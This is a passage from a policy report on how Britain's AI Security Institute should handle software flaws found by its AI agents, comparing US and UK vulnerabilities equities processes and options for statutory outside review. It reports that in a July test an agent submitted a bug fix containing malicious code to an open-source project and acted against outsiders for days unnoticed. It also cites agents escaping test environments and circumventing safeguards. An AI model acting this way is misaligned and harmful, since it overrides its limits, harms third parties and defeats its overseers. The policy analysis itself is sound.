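Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in software tells its maker first. According to the fourth position, before doing so, a government should ask whether the flaw would be more useful to its intelligence agencies, armed forces or police if it stayed secret. The United States and Britain each answer that question through a vulnerabilities equities process (VEP). In American usage, an "equity" is an interest that part of the government has in the decision, such as the Treasury's wish to have banking software fixed or a spy agency's wish to exploit it.

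### Why a government might keep a flaw

Intelligence agencies and police use unpatched flaws to get into the devices of people who take care not to be found. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, which oversees the use of surveillance powers in Britain, gives two examples of the benefits in *The Equities Process*: preventing terrorist attacks and identifying people who sexually exploit children. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, also argued in a blog post for keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017).

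Disclosure can also do harm. In Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*, Ian Levy, then technical director of the NCSC, gave two good reasons for withholding a flaw. There may be an overriding intelligence case, or disclosure could make the product's users less safe. The second reason could apply to old industrial equipment that nobody will ever patch, where an advisory might help attackers more than owners.

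These arguments justify keeping some flaws secret, but a government could do that without a formal process. The case for a formal process is that without one, the agency that finds a flaw would decide alone, and an intelligence agency has an obvious reason to favour its own use. The process makes the agency write down its reasons, listen to departments that would suffer if criminals found the same flaw, and reconsider the decision later.

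An institute has another reason to consult. Its testers may fully understand a flaw without knowing that a power company depends on the program, or that police are using the flaw in a live investigation. Colleagues elsewhere in government might know, and that information could be a reason either to delay disclosure or to speed it up.

### The American process

The process dates from the Obama administration, but the public had no official account of it until the Trump administration released an unclassified charter on 15 November 2017. According to The Washington Times (2017), the release followed growing concern about classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks.

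The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), gives priority to disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using it. The charter applies across the federal government and to its contractors. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The agency that found it sends a description to the process's secretariat, which the National Security Agency (NSA) runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.

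The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. Any agency that claims an interest has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation. If one disagrees, it has seven business days to seek consensus with the submitting agency and the secretariat. If they cannot settle the dispute, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly and can meet sooner if necessary.

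Ten departments and agencies sit on the board: the Departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), and the Office of Management and Budget. The NSA and Cyber Command attend as parts of the Defense Department, and the FBI as part of the Justice Department. Members try to agree and vote if they cannot. An agency that loses has five business days to contest the result through the National Security Council's system for settling disputes between departments.

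The board works through four groups of questions:

- Defence: how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to learn of the flaw, and whether the maker could fix it and users would install the fix.
- Operations: how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, military or police work, whether other means would serve, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source or method.
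- Commerce: what would happen to the government's relations with industry if its knowledge of the flaw came out.
- Foreign relations: what the same revelation would do to relations with other countries.

The charter gives no weights or passing score, so two boards could answer every question alike and still reach different decisions.

The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as advising some users on how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting the government's own use of the flaw. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the maker about the flaw within seven business days where possible. If the board chooses restriction, it must review the decision every year until the government discloses the flaw, or until the flaw becomes known or is fixed some other way.

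The board does not review every flaw. A flaw can be excepted if an agreement with a foreign or private partner, such as a non-disclosure agreement, restricts what the government may reveal, or if it involves sensitive operations. The rules for these exceptions are in a classified annex. The agency holding such a flaw records it internally and reports it to the board's chair. The charter also exempts flaws that security researchers or incident responders find and intend to disclose quickly.

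### The British process

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its Equities Process in November 2018. The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* describes three bodies in the process. The Equities Technical Panel consists of specialists from the intelligence agencies. The Equity Board sits above the panel and adds representatives of other departments when needed. A senior civil servant chairs it, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Equities Oversight Committee, chaired by the NCSC's chief executive, checks that the process works and can make decisions that the board refers to it.

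GCHQ starts by assuming that disclosure serves the national interest, and it needs a clear and overriding national security benefit to keep a flaw secret. ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community* reports that the decision-makers consider how the flaw could be mitigated and review every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears. The published accounts give no British equivalent of the American limits of five or seven business days for each step.

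The British and American systems differ in the role of the NCSC, the British body responsible for cyber defence. SecurityWeek's *UK Spy Agency Joins NSA in Sharing Zero-Day Disclosure Process* reports that the NSA, a foreign intelligence agency, runs the American secretariat, while the head of the NCSC normally makes the final decision in Britain. In 2018 that was Ciaran Martin, who later criticised AISI for testing without monitoring. In exceptional cases he could refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and then to the Foreign Secretary. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so its independence is limited. The British process also excludes flaws that partners such as the NSA have already considered and shared.

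IPCO began overseeing the process at GCHQ's invitation. Its inspectors visited twice in 2019 and found that decisions about individual flaws were careful and based on evidence. But IPCO questioned how far GCHQ was assessing the combined risk of these decisions over time, and asked it to consider how ministers could supervise the process better.

An agency's decision to keep each flaw secret might look reasonable even if the combined risk is too high. If an agency keeps 50 flaws, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking or being found by a criminal, the probability of at least one such event in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. These numbers are illustrative, because neither government publishes how many flaws it holds. A theft could also expose many flaws at once.

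By 2022 the inspectors were satisfied that the process was working effectively and that written records supported its decisions. That December, the UK Government's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner (Oversight Functions) Regulations 2022* turned the voluntary arrangement into a legal duty. The commissioner must now keep GCHQ's process under review through audits, inspections and investigations.

Neither government appears to have published a replacement for its process in 2025 or 2026, but some conditions affecting those processes have changed. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* noted that the second Trump administration had promised more offensive cyber operations, which could increase the government's demand for zero-days. In Britain, IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists the Equities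 Process among several duties the commissioner has taken on since 2017 without extra money. IPCO's budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4% to £15.31 million, and the office warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

### What outsiders know about the results

In the first official American count, which covers fiscal year 2023, ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time that year. The other ten were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so reviews of retained flaws do sometimes change the outcome.

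The figures do not show how many flaws the government kept, so 39 disclosures could reflect a strong preference for openness if there were 40 decisions, or the opposite if there were 400. Congress gets more information through a classified annual report to its intelligence committees. Zero Day explains that the law requires this report to include the number of flaws submitted and the number excluded from review.

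ODNI could not report how many of the 39 flaws makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. This is surprising, since the main reason for disclosing a flaw is to get it fixed. Under the charter, the agency that tells the maker should follow up, so individual agencies may know, but nobody adds up the results. Google Project Zero, by contrast, can account for almost all the flaws it reported over a decade.

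Britain publishes fewer figures. GCHQ has said that it reported flaws to the makers of every major mobile platform, according to Punchline Gloucester's *GCHQ doesn't always tell companies about vulnerable software*. This shows that GCHQ discloses some flaws, but not what proportion.

The best-known failure involved the US National Security Agency, which had developed an attack tool called EternalBlue from a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and released it. In May 2017, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers for ransom and disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. The destructive NotPetya attack used it the following month. According to SecurityWeek, the two attacks cost industry hundreds of millions of dollars.

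Defenders of retention point out that Microsoft released a fix two months before WannaCry. Ed Williams of the security firm Trustwave told SecurityWeek that the victims had very little defence in depth, meaning backup layers of protection. Both points are fair. Earlier disclosure would not have saved organisations that never installed updates, but it would have given everyone else more time to install the fix before a finished attack tool became public.

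WannaCry is strong evidence that an agency can lose a secret it has good reasons to guard. It is weaker evidence about the equities process, because the public record does not show whether the board considered this flaw or what it decided. Outsiders also cannot compare WannaCry with the attacks that retained flaws may have prevented, because governments keep most of those successes secret.

An institute would have more trouble keeping a flaw secret than the NSA did, because the model's developer might have a copy of the working attack and other users of the model could discover the flaw themselves.

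### Whether an institute's finds are covered

No published text for either process appears to mention AI institutes. But the American charter applies throughout the government, so it is broad enough to cover the US centre. The centre belongs to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and Commerce sits on the board. If the centre's agent finds a zero-day in commercial software, it would therefore seem that the flaw must be submitted unless an exception applies.

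Two exceptions might apply. The centre could argue that its test was security research and that it intended to disclose the flaw quickly. That reading would be natural for unclassified work at a standards body, but it is unclear under the charter whether a test designed to measure an AI model counts as research into the software the model attacks.

The centre depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and a developer might reasonably require secrecy about what its unreleased model can do. Under the exception for agreements, a secrecy clause that also covered flaws the model found in other companies' products could keep those flaws from both the board and the people able to fix them. An institute can avoid this by exempting flaws in third-party software from secrecy in every agreement with a developer.

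It is less clear whether Britain's process covers flaws found by AISI. GCHQ published the process in 2018, describing it as the way the UK intelligence community handles the flaws it discovers, and AISI is not part of that community. IPCO's 2019 report is broader, mentioning flaws found by analysts at GCHQ "or elsewhere within government". But it defines an equity as a vulnerability known to GCHQ, so a flaw known only to AISI would not yet qualify.

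IPCO's inspectors noticed this gap. GCHQ operates the process "on behalf of the whole of Government", according to IPCO's *Annual Report 2022*, so the inspectors asked how GCHQ made sure it considered flaws that other public authorities had discovered or acquired. They probably would not have needed to ask if an obvious rule already required those authorities to submit them. The 2022 regulations require the commissioner to review GCHQ's process but place no duty on the bodies that might submit flaws to it.

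Whether the government weighs a flaw for intelligence use could depend more on whom AISI contacts first than on the wording of the published texts. The NCSC helped AISI rebuild its testing environment after July, and AISI would naturally ask it for help with a serious flaw. Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, that conversation could make the flaw "known to GCHQ" and bring it into the Equities Process. The published texts don't clearly forbid AISI from writing directly to the software's maker instead.

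Safeguard flaws fit an equities review even less well. A way to bypass a model's refusals could interest an intelligence agency, but it might count as misuse of a product's ordinary functions rather than a vulnerability in a system. AISI already has a working arrangement for reporting such flaws to developers, and an equities review would mainly slow it down.

### The file-transfer flaw in the American process

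The effect of that delay is easier to judge with dates. Suppose the US centre finds the file-transfer flaw from the previous section on a Monday, day 0, and confirms it the next day. On day 2 it submits the flaw to the NSA's secretariat with a recommendation to disclose, instead of writing to the maintainers. The table assumes that each step takes the full time allowed and that there are no public holidays. For the first case, it also assumes that the board accepts an undisputed recommendation without waiting for a meeting.

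| Step | Time allowed | No agency objects | One agency objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre submits the flaw | As soon as practicable | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Secretariat alerts the agencies | 1 business day | Day 3 | Day 3 |
| Agencies respond | 5 business days | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Agencies try to agree | 7 business days | Not needed | Day 21 |
| Board votes to disclose | Next monthly meeting | Not needed | As late as day 51 |
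| Losing agency may contest | 5 business days | Not needed | Day 58 |
| Government tells the maintainers | 7 business days, where possible | Day 21 | Day 67 |

Under coordinated disclosure, the maintainers heard about the flaw on day 2 and released a fix on day 20. If they needed the same 18 days here, the fix would arrive on day 39 without an objection and on day 85 with one. In the disputed case, the 30-day disclosure deadline would pass on day 32, before the maintainers knew about the flaw.

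These are slow cases, since agencies can answer on the first day and the board can hold an urgent meeting. If the board met on day 21 and the later steps still took their full time, the maintainers would learn of the flaw on day 37. An agency could also contest the vote and send the dispute to the National Security Council, and the charter sets no deadline in days for that step. If the decision was to keep the flaw, the maintainers would not be told until at least the next review, perhaps a year later.

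The delay might be worthwhile if the review often led to a decision other than disclosure, but for this flaw it probably should not. Many programs use the library, a fix is feasible, and other people with similar AI models could find the same weakness. The flaw also has limited value for spying, because an attacker has to make the victim's program connect to a malicious server. The charter's own questions therefore favour disclosure, and asking them would mainly leave users exposed for longer.

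That reasoning would apply to most flaws an institute finds, because the risk that others will rediscover them is high. The exceptions would be flaws that nobody can fix and those whose immediate disclosure would endanger a live operation.

### Secrecy

Critics object that outsiders cannot tell whether the balancing is fair. Weaver (2019), in *The GCHQ's Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, observed that there was little data on how the American process worked. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an alliance of technology companies, welcomed Britain's publication but objected that almost all the people deciding came from the intelligence community. IPCO's *Annual Report 2018* gives this objection some support, since it lists the technical panel's members as coming from GCHQ, the NCSC, the other intelligence agencies and the Ministry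 of Defence.

A case from late 2022 shows how little the public may learn. The Record reports that GCHQ told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee about an incident in which, under its equities process, it had "no option" but to act on an unacceptable cyber security risk. The committee's published report conceals the cause, the action and the effect, so readers cannot tell whether the process worked well.

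A process can be secret from the public and still be checked. SecurityWeek complained in 2018 that neither process had realistically independent oversight, but IPCO's duty has had a legal basis since 2022, and the commissioner can demand documents. When the Foreign Secretary refused to hand over papers in an unrelated matter in 2024, the commissioner made a formal request under his legal powers and received them from the next Foreign Secretary that September. Such oversight can detect a careless process, but it gives software makers and users no chance to argue their side in a particular case.

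Sean Sullivan, then a security adviser at the firm F-Secure, suggested that the government publish how many flaws it discloses and how many it keeps secret. This seems a modest request, because yearly totals would not reveal any individual flaw. They would let the public see whether the government was disclosing flaws by default, as it had promised.

### A board built for dozens of flaws

AI could also overwhelm the process. The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Anthropic's models alone led to 5,087 reports to open-source projects in about a year, roughly 130 times as many. Wired-Gov mentions 271 flaws that an early version of Claude Mythos helped find in a single program, Firefox. Ten agencies could not properly discuss that many flaws at a monthly meeting.

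However, raw counts exaggerate the problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026) reports that only three of the 271 flaws warranted a CVE number. Most of the others would presumably not interest an intelligence agency. Officials can also settle easy cases and send only disputed ones to the board, as the American procedure already allows. An institute's own testing would add few flaws to the total.

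But filtering works only if somebody can judge each flaw quickly, and checking is already the slow part of AI-assisted discovery. A flaw waiting for review in an equities process stays secret, whereas a flaw in CVD becomes public when its deadline expires. A government that receives more flaws than it can review will therefore keep more of them secret without anyone deciding to.

One remedy would be for the institute to reverse that default and tell the maker about a flaw after a fixed short period, perhaps two business days, unless a named senior official had signed a reason to wait. The period would have to be short because it would be meant to catch the rare flaw that affects a live operation, which agencies should be able to recognise quickly.

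### Whether maintainers would trust the institute

AISI needs software maintainers who don't know it to read its reports and take them seriously. They have had unusually good reason to be suspicious of its reports and suggested fixes since July, when one of its agents offered an open-source project a working bug fix that contained malicious code. If AISI also reserved the right to withhold some flaws for intelligence use, maintainers might wonder whether it had told them about every flaw it found.

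Developers might have similar doubts. Some would probably object to giving AISI access to unreleased models if the tests also supplied tools for espionage, and even a few refusals would damage AISI's main work.

The NCSC offers the best reply. It is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that openly withholds some of the software flaws it finds, yet software makers still accept the NCSC's reports and the public still follows its advice. Being open about the conflict may preserve more trust than hiding it. But the NCSC gained its position as part of GCHQ, and everyone who deals with it knows that. AISI presents itself as a scientific body that measures risk, and has never told software makers whether the flaws it finds may go to intelligence agencies.

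AISI could at least answer that question by publishing a rule. It could promise never to keep a flaw for operational use, or it could admit that a minister may order a delay and set a maximum length. Maintainers would find the promise easier to trust, and the intelligence agencies would lose little by it, since they can run the same models themselves. Outsiders could check either rule against a public ledger of hashed findings, where a withheld flaw would appear as an entry with no matching disclosure. This check would work only if the rule required an entry for every flaw, including any that a minister had ordered AISI to keep.

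## Position five: outside oversight set by law

Most of the duties discussed so far would be voluntary, and AISI or its minister could later drop them. The fifth position is that Parliament should write the duties into law and give someone outside the institute the power to demand evidence of compliance.

### What a power to compel would add

AISI's account of July left some questions open, such as who approved the internet connection, though AISI may have thought the answers unimportant. An investigator with legal powers could demand the approval record, interview the person who signed it and compare AISI's logs with GitHub's. A reviewer without those powers can ask the same questions but has to accept a refusal, and may never learn that a relevant document exists.

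Such powers could also help AISI. If an investigator with full access to its records finds that the July failures were honest mistakes, outsiders have more reason to believe that finding than if AISI had chosen which papers to hand over.

Britain has faced a similar problem with dangerous biological research. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in Surrey and infected cattle on nearby farms. A government-funded institute and a vaccine company shared the site. The environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected the site but was also a major customer of the institute. Bill Callaghan's official review that December recommended separating these roles, and the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, later took over the inspections. The argument for the change held even if Defra's inspectors acted in good faith, because the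 same department wanted the research done and judged whether it was safe.

AISI's minister is in a similar position. The harm at Pirbright was much greater than the harm in July, since farmers lost whole herds, but the case for outside inspection also rests on the harm a test could cause. GCHQ already accepts this kind of check from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, on work far more secret than AISI's.

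### Ten gaps, mostly about companies

Parliament's fullest treatment of the subject so far is *Guardrails for growth*, which the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. None concerns an institute's own testing, but most have a counterpart in that testing. The last column of the table below extends the committee's list to AISI.

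| Gap the committee lists | Who would have to act | Counterpart for AISI |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risks | Government | How much risk a test may pose to outsiders |
| No statutory power to obtain models | Developers | An investigator's power to obtain AISI's records |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Developers | An outside check on the security changes AISI reported in October |
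| Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Developers | Binding rules on network access and containment during tests |
| No safety evidence required before release | Developers | Evidence before a test starts that the controls work |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers | A duty to report unsanctioned actions that reach outsiders |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Government, over developers | An outside power to suspend a test |
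| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | Developers of open-weight models | None, unless AISI releases attack tools |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Developers and others who cause harm | A way for affected parties to claim against AISI |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Developers, as employers | An outside channel for AISI staff who think a test is unsafe |

The fourth gap is the closest match. A company that uses a powerful model internally and an institute that tests one both run an agent on their own computers with fewer safeguards than the public version has. A containment law that applied only to companies would not cover a tester that has deliberately switched the filters off.

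The committee praises AISI's expertise and wants to protect its access to talent and the voluntary cooperation it depends on. It also points out that cooperation does not guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, or act when AISI disagrees with the company's assessment. In this view, AISI is the public's source of evidence about companies. The committee's examples of recent incidents, in which agents broke out of test environments, entered government systems and bypassed safeguards, also resemble the companies' cases more than AISI's.

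The committee also argues more broadly that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". AISI made such a decision when it judged that open internet access was an acceptable risk, and nobody accountable to Parliament is known to have approved that decision.

The committee objects that disclosure is optional. AISI disclosed its incident within a week, but the next director could decide differently, or could decide that a smaller incident did not merit a post. For redress, the committee proposes a digital rights framework with protections and remedies, alongside a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Because the duty names developers, it would not obviously cover an institute that runs someone else's model. The framework could help a person in the position of the July maintainer if it gave rights against whoever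 operated the agent.

The committee did not expect either measure to be enough alone. It also suggested targeted regulation, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention, and asked the government to explain how old and new laws would fit together.

Even a broadly worded duty might not apply to AISI. Under British constitutional law, an Act binds the Crown, which includes government departments, only if it says so or clearly implies it. In 2017 the Supreme Court applied this rule to the ban on smoking in enclosed public places and held that it did not bind state-run prisons. AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, so a law meant to cover its tests should say expressly that it binds the Crown.

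A second committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, considered public authorities as well as businesses among the users of AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, its MPs and peers found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, which leaves some people harmed by AI with no redress. The committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" that covers the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. An institute that tests models before release could reasonably count as part of that chain, though the committee was mainly concerned with matters such as discrimination, privacy and facial recognition.

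The government has not committed to either proposal. *AI Safety*, a briefing from the House of Commons Library, reports that Labour promised binding regulation in 2024 for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and that no such law had followed by October 2026. Narayan (2026) wrote to the business committee's chair on 23 September, saying only that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. Governments normally reply to a select committee within two months, so a formal reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due around mid-January 2027.

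### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

A reporting duty could come sooner through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in the Commons in November 2025. The bill would update the rules for organisations that provide essential services, such as energy, transport and health care, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. As introduced, it would require these organisations to notify their regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours.

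It was still a bill when Narayan announced amendments on 12 October 2026, in a speech at Imperial College London. Muncaster reports that the changes are meant to protect organisations from "loss-of-control" risks as well as attacks that use AI. They cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and would ensure that "serious AI incidents can be properly reviewed". Two days later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee promised to test the proposals against the evidence it was hearing, in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

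Near misses matter here because AISI's worst case was a near miss. The malicious code never entered the project, so a duty limited to incidents that caused damage would not have applied to it.

Narayan's announcement did not settle who would have to report or who would do the reviewing. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on which organisations it covered and how it defined an incident. She added that reporting needs to be paired with live oversight of agents, since an organisation cannot report what it has not noticed. AISI's agents had been acting against outsiders for about three days before its staff knew, so a 24-hour deadline that starts when the organisation becomes aware would have begun only after those three days.

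The bill as introduced would probably not have covered the July incident, because it does not regulate central government departments as such. It does include some public bodies, such as NHS trusts, because they provide an essential service. Ministers chose to hold departments to comparable standards through a policy, the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026. A department that breaks that policy has to explain itself to colleagues in government, without the risk of a fine that a regulated company faces.

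The other reason is that the bill's reporting duty was designed for victims. An electricity company, for example, reports an attack on the systems it needs to supply electricity. In July the attack came from AISI's systems, which kept working normally, and targeted a volunteer project that no cyber regulator supervises. Neither party would have had a clear duty to report it. The amendments would therefore have to require reports from whoever operates an agent that acts outside its permitted limits, and apply that duty to the Crown.

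Narayan also announced that AISI would work with the NCSC and the culture department on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. AISI has the expertise to review such incidents elsewhere, and ministers may well ask it to do so under the new law. If they do, a different body would have to review AISI's own incidents.

### What Parliament asked AISI

Most parliamentary questions after July were about the companies. Exactly a month after AISI published its report, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan. In the letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked four questions about the OpenAI agents that had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and four about a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funder. She asked what reporting requirements applied to "such incidents" and whether they were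 adequate, but did not mention AISI's own.

The business committee had trouble arranging a meeting with AISI. On 7 September its chair, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request made in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. The episode is evidence that a committee can do little about a slow reply beyond sending a letter of complaint. It is not evidence that AISI was avoiding questions about the incident, because the committee wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the future of work and seems to have asked before the incident.

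On 22 September the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four AI companies to give evidence. *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists suggested questions, including whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour and circumvented safeguards. AISI had just reported both from its own test. The committee also invited AISI, but the page lists no suggested questions for it.

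De Zoete appeared on 13 October. The witness list in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him on the last of three panels, with the Cabinet Office's top official and a director general from the business department. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, was on the first panel. Members may have raised the July incident, but the committee's announcement the next day does not mention it. Byrne's main complaint about the officials was that the government had still not decided how or when to act on AI.

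Committees have formal powers beyond inviting witnesses. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, for example, lists powers to require written evidence and documents and to examine witnesses. These powers are hard to use against an unwilling witness. In 2019 the Commons formally admonished Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, for refusing to appear before a committee, but he suffered no further penalty. Civil servants do appear, but under long-standing government guidance called the Osmotherly Rules, they speak on behalf of their ministers. If a committee asked an AISI official to say who approved the open connection, the official could give the answer the minister preferred.

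AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has made it even less clear who is responsible for overseeing it. The House appointed the business committee to examine the business department and its associated bodies, and AISI is no longer in that part of government. The committee called AISI anyway and nobody stopped it, but no committee is clearly responsible for examining AISI's tests.

MPs also need AISI's expertise. When Byrne questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 30 November about companies using AI to improve AI, Burnham answered by quoting a letter he had just received from the institute (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). MPs and ministers may ask fewer awkward questions about the conduct of a body they both rely on for expert evidence, even if nobody intends to spare it.

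### METR's promised review

AISI has promised one outside examination, a review by METR. Four months later, METR does not appear to have published the review, and neither organisation seems to have announced its scope, a date or the access METR would get.

Two other investigations appeared on 23 October. In its follow-up study of Mythos 5, AISI (2026) noted that Anthropic had "independently performed" its own analysis. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called AISI's work an "independent report". The two investigations were independent of each other, which helps in checking conclusions about the model. But one came from the organisation that ran the test and the other from the company that built the model. Both concentrated on the model's behaviour, so AISI's decisions before the test still need an outside reviewer.

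METR's work for AI companies gives some idea of what to expect. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and concentrated on one week of the agents' activity. In a published redaction statement, METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

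Six days would not be long enough for METR to read every message from AISI's runs, so it would have to sample them or rely on automated scanning. If it used only AISI's scanning results, it might miss the same things AISI missed. It would also need documents that a review of a model's behaviour does not require, such as the approval for the test and any warnings that staff had given.

The terms of such reviews vary widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their review for METR or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expected different terms in future. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before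 METR approved the final text.

These disclosures make METR more credible, since readers can see what the company was entitled to do. They also show that the organisation under review usually sets the limits. Anthropic did not use its veto, but a reviewer who knows a veto exists may write more cautiously.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of its hardest software tasks and a little additional information from Anthropic. This experience would help it interpret AISI's transcripts. But METR, like AISI, regularly runs agents and depends on the same developers for access to models, so it might be reluctant to condemn open internet access, which is common among testers.

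AISI could still make the review fairly independent by giving up control over it. It could publish the scope before the work starts, let METR choose which staff to interview, and promise that METR may publish on a fixed date, regardless of AISI's opinion of the result. AISI could limit redactions to listed grounds, such as working attack code and personal data, and METR could state how much AISI had removed. These terms would address most of the problem of AISI choosing its own reviewer, but they would not give METR any power over GitHub or the model developers, which hold part of the evidence.

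### Three models of outside review

Other fields have tried to solve these problems by setting up permanent investigators. The table compares three of them with METR's review.

| Reviewer | Who appoints | Who can compel evidence | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch | The transport secretary appoints the chief inspector | Inspectors can require testimony and documents by law | Reports and safety recommendations. Most witness statements and cockpit recordings stay private |
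| US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025 | The Department of Homeland Security | Nobody | Three reports |
| Inspector general of the US Commerce Department | The president, with the Senate's consent | The inspector general has access to department records and can subpoena documents from outsiders | Most reports, and a summary to Congress twice a year |
| METR's review of AISI | AISI | Nobody | Nothing so far |

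**Air accidents.** Under the international rules in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Witnesses can admit mistakes more freely because their statements normally stay out of other proceedings. This largely answers AISI's worry that penalties discourage candour, and cooperation is still required. Investigators also examine serious incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as a near collision between two aircraft.

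The investigators' recommendations are not binding, but whoever receives one must reply, normally within 90 days, and say what action they will take. The investigators belong to the transport department, so formal separation from government is not essential if the law protects their work. Military aviation is a less encouraging precedent, because the Ministry of Defence's own safety authority normally arranges the investigation when a British military aircraft crashes. This suggests that governments prefer to investigate their own accidents internally.

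The **Cyber Safety Review Board** was an attempt to apply this approach to computer security. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and its members came from government and industry. It could not subpoena anyone, and Congress did not act on a proposal to give it that power. The board still produced a harsh report in 2024 on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, concluding that better security at Microsoft would have prevented the intrusion. A board without legal powers can therefore do good work when its subject cooperates.

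The board had a weaker record of investigating government. Biden's executive order required it to begin with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian intelligence entered the networks of several federal agencies through a software update. The board reviewed a different problem first and never reported on SolarWinds. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Because the board was created by executive order, the administration could end its work without Congress's agreement.

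An **inspector general** monitors one department permanently and can investigate without waiting for an accident. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine testing at NIST's centre today, and the Commerce Secretary has no right to stop the investigation. Congressional committees can also subpoena the centre, although the majority party usually decides whether to do so. Inspectors general have a statutory basis, which the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. The statute kept their offices in existence but did not protect the people in them when President Trump removed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires.

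The National Audit Office is the closest thing Britain has to an inspector general for the Cabinet Office. It reports to Parliament, its head is an officer of the House of Commons, and it has a legal right to see departments' papers. In October 2017, five months after the WannaCry attack, it published an investigation of how the attack had affected the health service. It would not need a new law to examine how AISI manages test risks. But it mainly audits public spending, so it would have to hire people who can interpret an agent's transcripts. It also has no power to make an American developer hand over its logs.

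A minister could go further by setting up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005, which would allow the inquiry's chair to compel witnesses and documents. But the minister would decide whether to hold the inquiry and set its terms, and that could be the minister responsible for AISI.

The air accident model fits AISI best. Offensive agent tests, like flights, are useful but sometimes go wrong, and other testers need to learn from the failures. Parliament would have to improve the model in one respect, by giving someone other than the minister responsible for AISI, perhaps a Commons committee, a say in appointing the lead investigator. A permanent staff would be excessive for one institute with one known incident. The law could instead provide for a lead investigator who recruits specialists when a reportable incident occurs, and who could also investigate companies.

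### Delay, leaks and lost access

An accident investigator would start work only after an accident and would not approve tests. The risk of delay is therefore a good objection to an overseer who has to approve every test, but not to an investigator. An investigation would take up staff time, but AISI spent two months on its own review and security work anyway.

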